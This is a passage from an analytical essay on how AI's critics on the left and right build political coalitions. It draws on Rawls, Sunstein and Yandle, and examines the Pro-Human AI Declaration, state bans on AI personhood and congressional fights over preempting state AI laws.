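Rawls gave the example of three groups that accept the same principles for different reasons. The first belongs to a faith that teaches toleration, and the second follows a liberal philosophy such as Kant's or Mill's. The third has no complete philosophy but thinks that political values like fairness normally outweigh whatever conflicts with them.

This is an overlapping consensus only if each group believes the principles are right, not merely convenient. Rawls's test is whether a group would keep supporting them if it became powerful enough to do without the other groups' support.

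An agreement that fails the test is a modus vivendi, or truce. Rawls compared it to a treaty between two hostile states, which each state keeps only as long as it would lose more by breaking it. Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century both thought a ruler had a duty to uphold the true religion and suppress heresy. They could tolerate each other while neither could win, but either side would have stopped tolerating the other if it had become dominant.

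Some support for narrow child-safety rules looks like a truce, since a senator might prefer a broad duty of care if they no longer feared the other party's return to power.

A truce can turn into a consensus. Rawls suggested that most people hold their religious and moral doctrines loosely, so they can come to value toleration without first working out whether their doctrine supports it. If they later notice a conflict, they may revise the doctrine instead of giving up toleration. But he was describing a change over generations, and AI legislation is moving much faster.

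Rawls was also writing about the foundations of a constitution, and he thought people could settle only a few questions of justice by agreeing for different reasons. Gabriel applied the idea to AI alignment, but a statute on chatbots is very different from a constitutional right such as freedom of conscience. Rawls added that an agreement on principles is "worthless" unless people also agree on how to assess evidence when they apply them. AI's critics often lack that second agreement, since they dispute what would count as evidence of catastrophic risk.

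### Agreement on particulars

Cass Sunstein, a law professor, started from courts, where judges often agree on who should win a case but not on the deepest reason why. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), he argued that people who disagree about an abstraction tend to "move to a level of greater particularity". Judges do this when they settle a case on narrow grounds and leave the larger theory unresolved.

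One legislator may think that all deception is wrong, while another objects to it only when it does harm. Both can vote to make a companion chatbot disclose that it is not human, even if neither persuades the other.

Conversely, people can agree on an abstraction while disagreeing about what it requires. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, gives freedom of speech and equality under the law as examples. He considers such agreements crucial for writing a constitution, but thinks people living under one depend more on agreements about particular practices. In AI policy, "human flourishing" is such an abstraction, and California's reminder every three hours is a particular practice.

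Rawls describes people who share principles and differ only in the deeper beliefs that support them. The agreement Sunstein describes can be easier to reach because it doesn't require people to share even the principles. Sunstein also saw moral value in this kind of agreement, because people show respect when they decide a case without attacking each other's basic beliefs.

The disadvantage is that agreeing on one case does little to settle the next. The two legislators would probably disagree about a chatbot that tells a dying patient a comforting lie. They never agreed on why deception is wrong, so they can't use their earlier vote to decide this case.

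### Stix and Maas on AI policy

Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied Sunstein's idea to AI in *Bridging the Gap* (2021). They hoped to reconcile researchers working on near-term problems, such as biased algorithms, with those working on long-term dangers. The division between these groups was an early form of the quarrel between AI ethicists and the AI safety camp.

They proposed that the two groups set aside their theoretical dispute if they share an urgent practical problem and either nobody is likely to resolve the dispute soon or they lack the time to argue it through.

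Stix and Maas supported the proposal with cases from other technologies. In 2003 a public feud between two scientists, Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley, reduced the debate over nanotechnology to a caricature. By contrast, the scientists who opposed missile defence in the 1950s and 1960s largely agreed on concrete goals and helped prepare the way for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. A few chosen cases cannot prove that unity produces better policy. The treaty also ended in 2002, when the United States withdrew. By then the Soviet Union no longer existed, and American officials worried more about missiles from smaller states.

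Stix and Maas suggest that researchers could agree to limit AI that manipulates people without their knowledge. Some support this limit because companies already use personal data to steer what people do. Others support it because they fear that one generation could someday use advanced AI to fix its own values permanently. Stix and Maas also suggest rules on military AI, action against AI-made disinformation, and norms for publishing research that others could misuse.

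They also described how such agreements can fail. The parties never work out where their agreement ends, so it may break down suddenly when AI changes or a new question comes up. A quick deal on one policy may also cut short a conversation that would have led both sides to a better one.

They most feared an agreement on vague principles. They contrasted the statement that "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development" with a certification scheme that names its safety tests, which would change what companies do. A coalition that settles for the statement stops arguing about principles but gets no policy. To avoid this, they proposed tying every agreement to a specific, practical measure.

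Stix and Maas admitted that calling AI policy urgent is a judgment that others may reject. The tech right rejects it, so mainly AI's critics can reach this kind of agreement. Those critics also disagree with each other more than the researchers Stix and Maas had in mind did, since those researchers mostly shared the aim of responsible AI. But senators only need to vote the same way, which takes less trust than running a joint research programme.

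### A ban on legal personhood for AI

Legal personhood is the ability to hold legal rights and duties. Corporations have it, so they can own property, sign contracts and pay damages. No American law gives it to AI systems, and Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have passed laws to prevent judges from granting it, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026). Legislators in 12 states have introduced such bills since 2022. Oklahoma's House passed one by 94 to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* also calls for a ban on AI personhood.

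Suppose a union, a church and an AI safety group campaign together for a ban on legal personhood for AI. The union wants to keep companies liable. If an AI system were a legal person, an employer whose scheduling software broke the law could blame the software, which has no money to pay anyone. Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood* reports the same concern among lawmakers and legal experts.

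The church believes that only humans can be persons. In *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, a paper for the Institute for Family Studies, Ehrett (2026) argues that American law historically reserved rights such as free speech for human beings because of beliefs about their created nature. Thaddeus Claggett, who sponsored Ohio's bill, appeals to the doctrine that God made only humans in his image.

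The safety group wants humans to stay in control. An AI system that could own property and run companies might gain wealth and power at everyone else's expense. If AI systems could vote, a company could create as many voters as it liked by copying them.

The partners would do well to campaign for the ban without promoting each other's reasons. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* points out that the states that deny personhood to AI have also declared embryos to be people. A union whose members disagree about abortion can endorse a ban on AI personhood, but not a general theory of who counts as a person. Idaho's law also denies personhood to animals and environmental entities, which would put off environmentalists who might have supported a ban limited to AI.

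The three partners need different clauses even within a law about AI. Recent bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin combine several of these clauses, and the partners would probably see them as follows.

| Clause | Union | Church | Safety group |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI cannot bear responsibility for harm | Essential | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| AI cannot own property or hold corporate office | Acceptable | Acceptable | Essential |
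| AI cannot marry | Acceptable | Essential | Acceptable |
| AI is not conscious or sentient | Unnecessary | Welcome | Risky |

The partners' agreement on the first three clauses is more than a truce, because none of them would want to repeal the ban even if they came to dominate politics. It therefore passes Rawls's test of whether an agreement would survive a shift in power. It isn't an overlapping consensus in his full sense, because the partners share a rule but not a conception of justice. His test also covers only changes in power, so an agreement that passes it may still break down when the facts change.

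### If some AI systems could suffer

Suppose researchers then find strong evidence that some AI systems can suffer. Scientists still disagree about whether AI can be conscious at all, and The Regulatory Review notes that Anthropic describes its own model's moral status as "deeply uncertain".

The union would have no reason to change its mind, because a company should pay for the harm its system does to workers whether or not the system feels pain. The union might even welcome rules on the treatment of AI, since they would make replacing people more expensive.

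A different discovery could weaken the union's support. The researchers Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that letting advanced AI systems own property and make contracts could help the law hold them accountable. AI Frontiers describes a case in which an autonomous agent harms someone but no person or company is clearly at fault. If the victim could collect damages from the agent's assets, the union's concern with liability would become an argument for limited personhood. The union would probably prefer the simpler solution of strict liability, which makes a company pay for the harm without proof of fault.

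No evidence about AI would change the church's support for the ban, at least if the church reasons as Claggett does. He told reporters that "it makes no difference the ability of a donkey to speak", because the donkey would still not be human. His belief is about what humans are, so no experiment on a machine could refute it. The church would still have to decide whether tormenting an AI system is wrong. Many Christians condemn cruelty to animals without thinking that animals are persons, so the church could support both the ban and a law against cruelty to AI.

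The safety group would probably split. Being able to suffer doesn't make a system less dangerous, so the case for control remains. But many effective altruists in the safety camp think suffering matters equally whoever feels it, and they may find it wrong to leave a suffering being with no standing in court. Some may also fear that refusing to recognize such systems would cause conflict with them. These members might prefer a narrower law that denies AI votes and property but lets a human guardian sue on its behalf.

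Most of the coalition would therefore survive, but it would agree only on the parts of the ban that assume nothing about what AI can feel. The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1769* would declare AI systems non-sentient for all purposes under state law, and the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* contains a similar declaration. Once the evidence appeared, the safety group could not defend such a clause, and the union would gain nothing by defending it. A later legislature can repeal a statute, so The Regulatory Review goes too far when it objects that such laws close the question permanently, but repeal is often difficult.

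The evidence would also cause problems for one part of the Declaration's ban, which says nobody should design AI systems that deserve personhood. All three partners could agree to that before the evidence appeared, but they would then disagree about whether somebody had already built such a system.

### The argument from survival

Some AI safety advocates try to avoid disputes about values by appealing to something that every value depends on. Their argument has four steps.

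1. People can pursue their values, whatever they are, only while there are living humans.
2. So everyone who values anything has a reason to prevent human extinction.
3. Advanced AI could cause human extinction, and rules on its development could make that less likely.
4. People can therefore support those rules without agreeing on values.

Thomas Hobbes took a similar approach to the religious and political conflicts of the seventeenth century. According to Rawls, Hobbes appealed to people's fear of death and their wish for a comfortable life because he saw "no other common foothold for political argument".

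The first premise is roughly true. An environmentalist may value forests that would flourish without people, and a believer may hope for an afterlife, but few of either want humanity to end. The argument fails between the second step and the fourth, because someone can have a reason to prevent extinction without accepting every rule that might help. People risk death for their faith, for their freedom, and sometimes just to save time. The argument also needs the premise that each person thinks the rule is worth its drawbacks, and that judgment depends on their values and their beliefs about the facts.

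People disagree most obviously about probability. Suppose a rule would reduce the risk of extinction by a fifth. Someone who puts the risk at 10% thinks the rule would lower everyone's chance of dying by 2 percentage points. A sceptic who puts it at 0.01% thinks the rule would lower that chance by 1 in 50,000. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at roughly $13 million. At that rate, the rule is worth about $260 to the sceptic and $260,000 (or as much as they can afford) to the worried person. Both should accept a testing requirement that costs each American $50, but only the worried person should accept a long halt to AI that costs each American $5,000 in lost income.

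So people who disagree about the danger can still agree to take cheap precautions and to find out more. Arnold and Toner recommend investing in better ways to measure AI's abilities and risks, because current tests are crude and companies can pick the flattering results. Better measurement may bring the estimates closer together, though Stix and Maas observe that people also disagree about how probable a harm must be to justify action, which no measurement can settle. The calculation also counts only the deaths of people now alive. Someone who cares about the billions who might be born if a catastrophe is avoided would pay far more, and whether to count them is a dispute about values.

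Everyone would benefit from survival, but a halt would harm some people more than others. Electricians would lose work on data centres, and some patients would wait longer for a drug that AI might have helped to find. A government could compensate the electricians, though Sanders might want to pay them from a public fund and Hawley would want them to have jobs. It could not compensate a patient who died waiting. Supporters of a halt can reply that the patient would die in a catastrophe too, but that persuades only people who already think a catastrophe is fairly likely.

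Someone must also have the power to stop AI, and the survival argument does not settle who. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against giving this power to a central government regulator. It warns that leading AI companies could gain great influence over the regulator, even without corruption, and that capture by industry is far from the only problem. A legislature could reduce the danger by dividing the power. For example, it might let an agency halt a project for 30 days and require a court to approve a longer halt. Critics on the right and left would still argue about who appoints the head of the agency, but neither side would have to trust that person with the final decision.

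Some people think that a government strong enough to stop AI is more dangerous than AI. To enforce a halt, officials might have to monitor large computing centres and inspect private research, and they might keep the most powerful systems for themselves. Hobbes's version of the argument shows why this worry is reasonable, since he used the fear of death to justify obeying even an absolute ruler. John Locke objected that people would be foolish to seek protection from one another by submitting to a ruler who could do them far more harm.

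Supporters of regulation can fairly answer Locke's objection by pointing out that somebody will control advanced AI anyway. If governments stay out, a few companies will control it, and voters cannot remove their leaders. Congress could also confine a law to the handful of companies that train the largest systems and make it expire unless legislators renew it. These limits should satisfy many people who worry about surveillance, but they will not satisfy someone who thinks governments rarely give up emergency powers, even if that person values human survival as much as anyone.

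### Bootleggers and Baptists

Companies have their own reasons for joining a coalition. The economist Bruce Yandle described such coalitions in *Bootleggers and Baptists*, which he published in 1983 while executive director of the FTC. He had assumed that regulators chose expensive rules because they didn't understand economics. When he talked to them, he found that many understood it well, and that some companies feared he would get rid of the rules.

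He explained this with laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support the laws because they think drinking is wrong, and bootleggers support them because they shut down legal competitors for a day. The Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to vote for the laws, while the bootleggers quietly contribute some of their profits. Officials are content because the laws are easy to administer.

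In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle added that the commercial partner cares more about a rule's details than its principle. Baptists might like a ban on drinking on Sundays, but bootleggers would oppose it because they want to reduce competition without reducing drinking. The moral partner risks getting a rule that upholds its principle but is worded to suit the commercial partner.

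One of Yandle's examples is the Clean Air Act of 1977, which required new coal-fired power plants to install costly scrubbers even if they burned clean coal. Most environmental groups and eastern producers of dirty coal welcomed the rule. The eastern producers' competitors in the West sold coal with less sulphur. Another example is the protection of the northern spotted owl in the early 1990s. The timber company Weyerhaeuser restricted logging on 320,000 acres of its own land, but the rules also closed more than five million acres of federal forest to loggers. Lumber prices soared, and the company's earnings for the first quarter of 1992 rose by 81%.

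AI policy is open to the same problem. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites the economist George Stigler's view that industries generally obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. It argues that such capture is more likely where technology changes quickly, companies know much more than regulators and a few firms hold most of the resources. *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*, published in the libertarian magazine Reason, applies Yandle's theory to Sam Altman, who in May 2023 asked the Senate to regulate AI. A company of OpenAI's size can afford to comply more easily than a start-up can, as the tech right also argues.

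Altman may have been sincere. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, notes that companies in these alliances can share the advocates' concerns, but that the rules still tend to burden small firms and newcomers most. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues accept that industry has an important role in policymaking, but warn that its involvement can lead policy to put private interests above public welfare.

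Yandle lists some signs that a commercial partner has influenced a rule. The rule may require a particular technology instead of a result, set stricter standards for new plants than for old ones, or exempt whatever already exists. An AI law that required safety tests only for models released after it took effect would fit this pattern, as would a law on children's chatbots that exempted homework assistants.

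He chose cases that fit his theory and did not measure how often such alliances form. A company's profit also does not make a rule bad. The owls kept their forest even though Weyerhaeuser made money. The same group can have both moral and financial motives. The actors' union argued for New York's label law as a protection against deception, but it also had jobs to protect. Companies can also profit from having no rules, in which case the people who sincerely defend free markets are the Baptists.

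Suppose AI developers offer money and lobbyists to the campaign against AI personhood. In return, they ask for a clause making whoever uses an AI system responsible for the harm it does. The church and the safety group may not object, since a human remains responsible. But the union joined to keep companies liable, and the clause could make a nurse liable for the mistakes of a diagnostic program that the hospital bought from a developer.

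The developers would also gain from declaring AI non-sentient, because nobody could then require them to treat their systems well. Yandle thought that rules resulting from a hard-won political bargain were difficult to reform, though new information could weaken support for them. Strong evidence that AI can suffer might weaken support for the declaration in this way. But if the safety group asked the legislature to delete it, the church would defend it on principle and the developers would pay for the campaign to keep it.

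## What did the Pro-Human AI Declaration settle, and what did it leave open?

That campaign is imaginary, but unions, churches and AI safety groups did endorse a ban on AI personhood in March 2026, along with 32 other principles. The Future of Life Institute had gathered about 90 people in New Orleans to agree on them. According to Nguyen (2026), in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, the attendees did not know who else was coming until they walked into the room. Nguyen dates the meeting to early January, but the organizer's event page for *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* gives January 26 to 28.

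Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who co-founded the institute, invited the participants. The institute deliberately left out the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, who directs its Futures Program, told Nguyen that the companies' interests had come to dominate other conferences because of their size and money. The institute had included the industry in its 2017 conference at Asilomar, California, which produced 23 principles for AI research. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind endorsed them.

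Accounts of the drafting differ slightly. Bracy, who was in New Orleans, writes that the participants created the text together over two days. The institute's launch release, *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026), says the coalition wrote it at several workshops and then met in New Orleans to ratify it. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, helped with the drafting but could not attend the meeting. Most likely the participants revised an existing draft. The version on the event page repeats one principle, which may be why Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) counted 34 principles instead of 33.

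The institute wrote the preamble under its own name. In the institute's printed version of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, the signatories agree only "with the spirit of the following principles". So they have not endorsed the preamble's complaint about an "influential fringe" that wants to alter or replace humanity, and they may still object to the wording of individual principles.

By December 5, 2026, 908 people and 313 organizations had signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. The organizations include the teachers' union, the actors' union, the Progressive Democrats of America, the Institute for Family Studies, the Congress of Christian Leaders and PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI. The individuals include Steve Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's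 national security adviser.

The range of signatories is more impressive than the total. The list of organizations includes many tiny businesses and an entry called "Self", and it lists the Human Line Project and the Transparency Coalition twice each. The AFL-CIO's Tech Institute has signed but the federation itself has not, and The Verge had to correct Nguyen's article on this point.

### The statement on superintelligence

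The Future of Life Institute had first tried a much shorter text, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that "it will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports going ahead. By July 2026 it had more than 71,000 signatures. Bannon, Beck, Rice and Bengio signed it, as did Prince Harry, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025).

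The signatories had different reasons, some of which the institute published in Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore called superintelligent machines "unacceptably dangerous and immoral". The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained about companies that want AI to "groom our kids" and make "zillions of dollars serving ads". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. However, the sentence he signed calls for a prohibition.

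The Declaration's third principle repeats the demand with a small change. The earlier statement required scientists to agree that superintelligence "will be done" safely, but the Declaration requires them to agree only that it "can be done" safely. This is weaker, because a safe method may exist without every company using it.

### Rules and aspirations

Stix and Maas had wanted coalitions to tie every agreement to a specific measure. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the institute, asked for something similar when he opened the New Orleans meeting. Richardson, who took part, recalls in *Keep the Future Human* that Aguirre wanted actionable progress instead of abstract ideals.

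About 15 of the Declaration's 33 principles state a usable rule, meaning that an official could tell from the facts whether somebody had broken it, though several cases are close. The principle requiring an off-switch is usable once someone defines a "powerful" system, because an engineer can try to shut the system down. The principle on sharing AI's benefits "broadly" is not, because Sanders could say that it requires public ownership and Andreessen could say that cheaper goods already satisfy it.

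| Theme | Usable rules | Examples of usable rules | Examples of disputed wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping Humans in Charge | 4 of 7 | Off-switches, no self-replicating systems | "strong public buy-in" |
| Avoiding Concentration of Power | 1 of 6 | No government bailouts | "shared broadly", "authentic value" |
| Protecting the Human Experience | 3 of 7 | Labels on AI content, tests of chatbots before release | "essential experiences" for children |
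| Human Agency and Liberty | 2 of 6 | No legal personhood, a right to delete personal data | "empower, rather than enfeeble" |
| Responsibility and Accountability | 5 of 7 | Liability for defects, criminal penalties for some executives | "undue influence" over rules |

The vaguest theme is concentration of power, where the signatories' economic views differ most. The declaration's sentence about sharing prosperity broadly is nearly the same as one in the Asilomar principles, which Altman and Musk endorsed. "Authentic value" is also vague. A union might say that software that replaces nurses creates none, and a pastor might say the same of an AI girlfriend, but an investor could reply that customers willingly pay for both. "Human flourishing", a phrase the White House has also used to justify cutting regulation, appears only in the preamble.

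Even the usable rules leave drafters much to decide. The labelling principle covers any AI content that people could reasonably mistake for human work, but it doesn't mention satire, penalties or who may sue, on which the laws of New York, California and the EU differ. The scope of the ban on systems that "autonomously self-improve" depends on how much human supervision makes an improvement no longer autonomous. Aguirre told the meeting that Anthropic's Claude could already write and improve its own code, so a strict reading might forbid products that millions of people use.

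The principles can also conflict, and the Declaration does not rank them. Protecting children may require age checks, which burden the privacy and free speech that other principles protect. Another principle would require a chatbot acting as a therapist to follow the profession's rules on "mandated reporting". The chatbot might then have to tell the authorities what a teenager had confided about abuse at home, even if the teenager invoked the principle that people should control their personal data.

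### Safety, dignity and liberty

The Declaration requires "independent safety standards" for AI but doesn't specify which dangers they should cover. Bengio wants systems that cannot harm people, "whether through misalignment or malicious use". Megan Garcia, who also signed, is campaigning because of what a chatbot said to her son. These aims are compatible, since a standards body could test both whether a system escapes human control and whether it encourages suicide. The signatories would mainly have to agree on what to test first and how much to spend.

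Similarly, Gage writes that the AI safety camp uses "accountability" for model evaluations, while the AI populists use it for antitrust cases and subpoenas. A government could pursue both.

Disagreement about dignity is harder to resolve by doing more of everything. The Declaration uses the word only in its preamble, which promises AI tools that "enhance human dignity". According to Richardson, participants in New Orleans distinguished the dignity every person inherently has from social dignity, which bad treatment can erode. They also thought that being human involves vulnerability and dependence on others. The AFL-CIO ties dignity to work.

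People can all support human dignity and still want different laws on a robot sold to wash and dress frail people at home. Someone who associates dignity with independence may want insurers to pay for the robot, so that an old man no longer has to ask his daughter for help. Someone who associates it with family bonds may think the robot removes the care that mattered most. A care workers' union may expect its members to lose their jobs.

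The declaration's liberty principle says AI must not curtail "individual liberty, freedom of speech, religious practice, or association". Suppose a Christian school uses AI to search applicants' social media posts and rejects teachers who disagree with its views on marriage. A church might defend this as religious practice and see a law against it as the real threat to liberty. A teachers' union might say the school is punishing applicants for their speech.

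The principle does not help much here, because it restricts only what AI may do, while the dispute is over what the school and the state may do. It also does not limit the officials who regulate AI, although the tech right sees them as a danger to liberty and many conservatives worry about government censorship.

Supporters have promoted the Declaration with arguments that might put off other supporters. In the launch release, Michael Toscano accused Silicon Valley and the federal government of "a transhumanist project to supplant the human person and our families". Ekō, an online campaign group, asks people to sign the Declaration, saying that billionaires are using AI "to make the rich even more filthy rich" and complaining about energy bills. None of the 33 principles mentions transhumanism or energy bills.

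### What the principles omit

The principles also do not mention discrimination, copyright, the environment or competition with China. Any of these could have started an argument, so leaving them out may have made agreement possible. This explanation is most convincing for discrimination. Richardson reports that participants discussed people affected by algorithms in employment and lending, but no principle covers unequal treatment or unequal results. Endorsing disparate impact would probably have driven away conservatives, and ruling it out would have driven away many on the left. The drafters could have written that AI must not discriminate and let each side interpret that, as they did with liberty, but the word "discriminate" may have been too closely tied to the quarrel over "woke AI".

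Leaving out China probably helped too. One signatory, Beatrice Fihn, led the campaign for a treaty banning nuclear weapons. She and a nationalist who distrusts treaties can both support a ban on superintelligence if the text doesn't specify whether America would stop alone or only with other countries. But the tech right's main objection is that China would carry on developing it, and the Declaration gives its supporters no shared answer.

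The other two omissions, copyright and the environment, are harder to explain by fear of a split between left and right. Copyright mainly divides artists from people who want AI developers to use their work freely, and both groups include people from across the political spectrum. The Declaration would let people remove personal data from training sets, but this would not help a novelist whose book is in one. On the environment, Hawley and Sanders both want data centres to stop pushing up household electricity bills. A principle on bills might have won support from both sides, even if one on climate change could not.

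The declaration also omits some points that the participants agreed on. Joe Allen, the former *War Room* editor, told Nguyen they quickly agreed that AI alone should not control lethal autonomous weapons. The final text forbids AI systems designed to control weapons of mass destruction but would allow an armed drone that chooses its own targets. An omission is therefore weak evidence that the participants disagreed.

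The AFL-CIO's Tech Institute added its own statement to cover several of the subjects the declaration omits. The Project Liberty Institute, a technology policy group, wrote beside its signature that the provisions on liability and competition "will need elaboration". The NAACP and the Sierra Club, two of the country's best-known civil rights and environmental groups, are not on the list of organizations that signed. The omissions may not be the reason, but the declaration contains little on either group's main concerns.

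### What does 94% approval prove?

Nguyen reports that even the least popular principle won the approval of 94% of the participants. If all 90 or so voted, about five people opposed it. That is remarkable agreement for a group that included progressive Democrats and Trump supporters, but the institute had chosen who voted. Bracy writes that the participants were "Bernie-to-Bannon" but "all had the same values about how AI should be governed".

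The choice of guests can greatly affect how much agreement a meeting finds. Suppose 60% of progressive activists and 30% of conservative activists would accept a certain principle. An organizer who invites 45 of each at random can expect about 45% of the room to approve it. Another organizer talks to people beforehand, invites only those who seem likely to agree, and is right about 95% of them. About 95% of that room will approve the principle, though activists in general are still divided.

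Tegmark talked to at least some groups beforehand. Weingarten said her side had spent a lot of time talking to him in the preceding months. This is a sensible way to build a coalition, but it makes the vote weak evidence of what unions, churches or conservatives as a whole think. In the institute's own poll of likely voters, support for the least popular principle was only 69%.

The participants may have selected the principles too. If they dropped every sentence that many of them disliked, the rest were bound to do well in the final vote. Neither Nguyen nor the launch release lists any rejected sentences, so it is hard to know how much disagreement that vote left out.

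The vote still shows that some influential people on the left and right can accept the same fairly detailed text. Many of them then signed it publicly, which took some courage for those whose supporters dislike the other side. But voting for the principles didn't require anyone to accept a tax, a delayed medicine or the loss of construction work to secure the benefits.

Javorsky kept hearing participants say that they would "not have the luxury of debating all of those other issues" if they got AI wrong. This resembles the argument from survival, and it is a good reason to set aside disputes that have little to do with AI. A union and a church can campaign together for off-switches while disagreeing about immigration. But they cannot postpone a dispute about discrimination if they want a law on hiring software.

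### Awkward allies and a first step

Some critics object to the alliance itself. Spitfire News describes left-wing organizers at Humans First working with Allen, who voted for Trump and has used a slur for people with intellectual disabilities to describe most opinions about AI. These critics worry that progressives who campaign beside Allen or Bannon make them more respectable, and so strengthen them on issues where progressives still oppose them.

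A critic on the right thinks conservatives are the ones being used. Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* claims that people from effective altruism (EA) built a fake grassroots movement to infiltrate the right, and that recruiting Allen was a sophisticated part of the plan. It calls the Future of Life Institute "EA-funded".

Dossier is right that the institute had much control. It chose the guests, wrote the preamble and got its demand on superintelligence into the text almost unchanged, while the unions' demand for a share of the wealth became the phrase "shared broadly". But the institute did not create conservative opposition to AI. Allen had spent five years discussing transhumanism with Bannon on *War Room*, and many other signatories lead organizations with their own members and aims.

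In *Pro-human AI declaration brings together unlikely group calling for trustworthy tech*, an NBC News report, Allen answered the objection about allies by saying that every human being, "even one's ideological opponents", should have some say over the technology. That is a good argument for letting opponents speak, but it doesn't show that anyone should campaign with them. Weingarten's argument is more practical. She thinks her union alone can put only limited pressure on legislators, but that legislators will be nervous if other unions, religious groups and people from the opposing party join it. A progressive can accept her reasoning and still refuse to help Bannon with anything else.

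The declaration's vagueness is harder to defend. Bracy, a supporter, concedes that the text "lacks the necessary narrative coherence" to serve as a political statement. But the organizers never presented it as a finished programme. Aguirre called it a "North Star" for the movement, and Weingarten told Nguyen that "you start with a statement of principles".

The Asilomar principles are a discouraging precedent. Aguirre says that some of the people he worked with then now run companies racing to build human-level AI. But those principles relied largely on developers to restrain themselves, while the Declaration's supporters want legislators to restrain them. The supporters can therefore succeed without a promise from Altman or Musk if they win enough votes.

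Some supporters have moved on to policy. Aguirre co-founded the Pro-Human AI Coalition, a group of more than 50 organizations that plans to coordinate work on state, federal and international rules. It wants AI to be "safe, democratized, and fair". Gage notes that Andreessen's investment firm uses "democratize AI" to mean open-source software with few rules, while the AI populists use it to mean public ownership. The coalition will have to choose between these meanings, or combine them, before it can draft a law on who controls the technology.

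## Has shared concern about AI risk produced shared law?

Eight months before the Declaration appeared, AI's critics on the left and right won their biggest victory in Congress by getting a provision removed from President Trump's tax and spending bill. The provision, which the House passed in May 2025, would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Republican senators rewrote it as a condition on federal broadband money, so a state could keep its laws if it gave up some of the funds. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

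Two Democrats, Maria Cantwell and Edward Markey, and two Republicans, Marsha Blackburn and Susan Collins, sponsored the amendment that removed it, according to Gage. More than 290 state lawmakers had already opposed the idea.

These opponents wanted to save different laws. Blackburn's state, Tennessee, protects singers from AI copies of their voices, and she argued that states should be free to protect children online until Congress did so. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted for the House bill without noticing the clause, then attacked the clause as a violation of states' rights. Sanders and Warren did not want to free large technology companies from the few rules they faced. Many in the AI safety camp wanted states to regulate the most powerful models because Congress was not doing so.

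They didn't have to agree on which state laws were good. A conservative who disliked Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination could still vote to let Colorado keep it, so that Tennessee could keep its own.

The vote total overstates how many senators cared about state AI laws. Ted Cruz of Texas led the Senate campaign for the moratorium but voted to remove it after a compromise with Blackburn collapsed and he was certain to lose. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it.

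Passing a bill takes more agreement than deleting a clause. Suppose a bill has four clauses, each acceptable to 80 of the 100 senators. If objections to the different clauses are independent, only about 41 senators will accept all four (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41), well short of the 60 votes that most bills need. Real senators often accept a clause they dislike in exchange for one they want, so this calculation underestimates support. But such trades work only if each side thinks it is gaining.

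### Preemption after the moratorium

Supporters of preemption soon tried again. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported in November that Republicans were circulating new wording. Gage says they also tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes, but that failed too.

Trump signed his executive order in December. Only Congress or a court can override a state law, so the order works indirectly. It created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states with the loss of broadband money. It also directed officials to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws but leave child-safety laws alone, a concession to the Republicans who had fought the moratorium. Lawsuits are a slow way to override state laws. The Justice Department joined the lawsuit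 against Colorado's law in April 2026, but a win would not have removed any other state's law.

The main proposals in Congress in 2026 would take some powers from the states in exchange for federal regulation of AI developers. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act in June. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that the draft would suspend state laws on AI development for three years and require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. It would also write some existing federal programmes into law (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*).

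House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and unions and consumer groups opposed it. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

Blackburn wrote her own bill, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, to end what its full title calls "Regulatory Interstate Chaos". She had just saved the states' powers, objecting in 2025 that Congress would remove state rules before it had written federal ones. Her bill would give AI developers a duty of care towards their users and make certain companies report AI-related layoffs every quarter, according to her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a similar exchange. Their draft combined a duty of care and a federal power to block unsafe models with an override of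 state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

A trade like this can split the coalition that defeated the moratorium. Some AI safety advocates may gladly give up a patchwork of state rules for a federal power to stop a dangerous model. Unions get much less from that power and could lose state protections for workers if the override is broad. Three years is also a long time to suspend state laws when the technology changes every few months.

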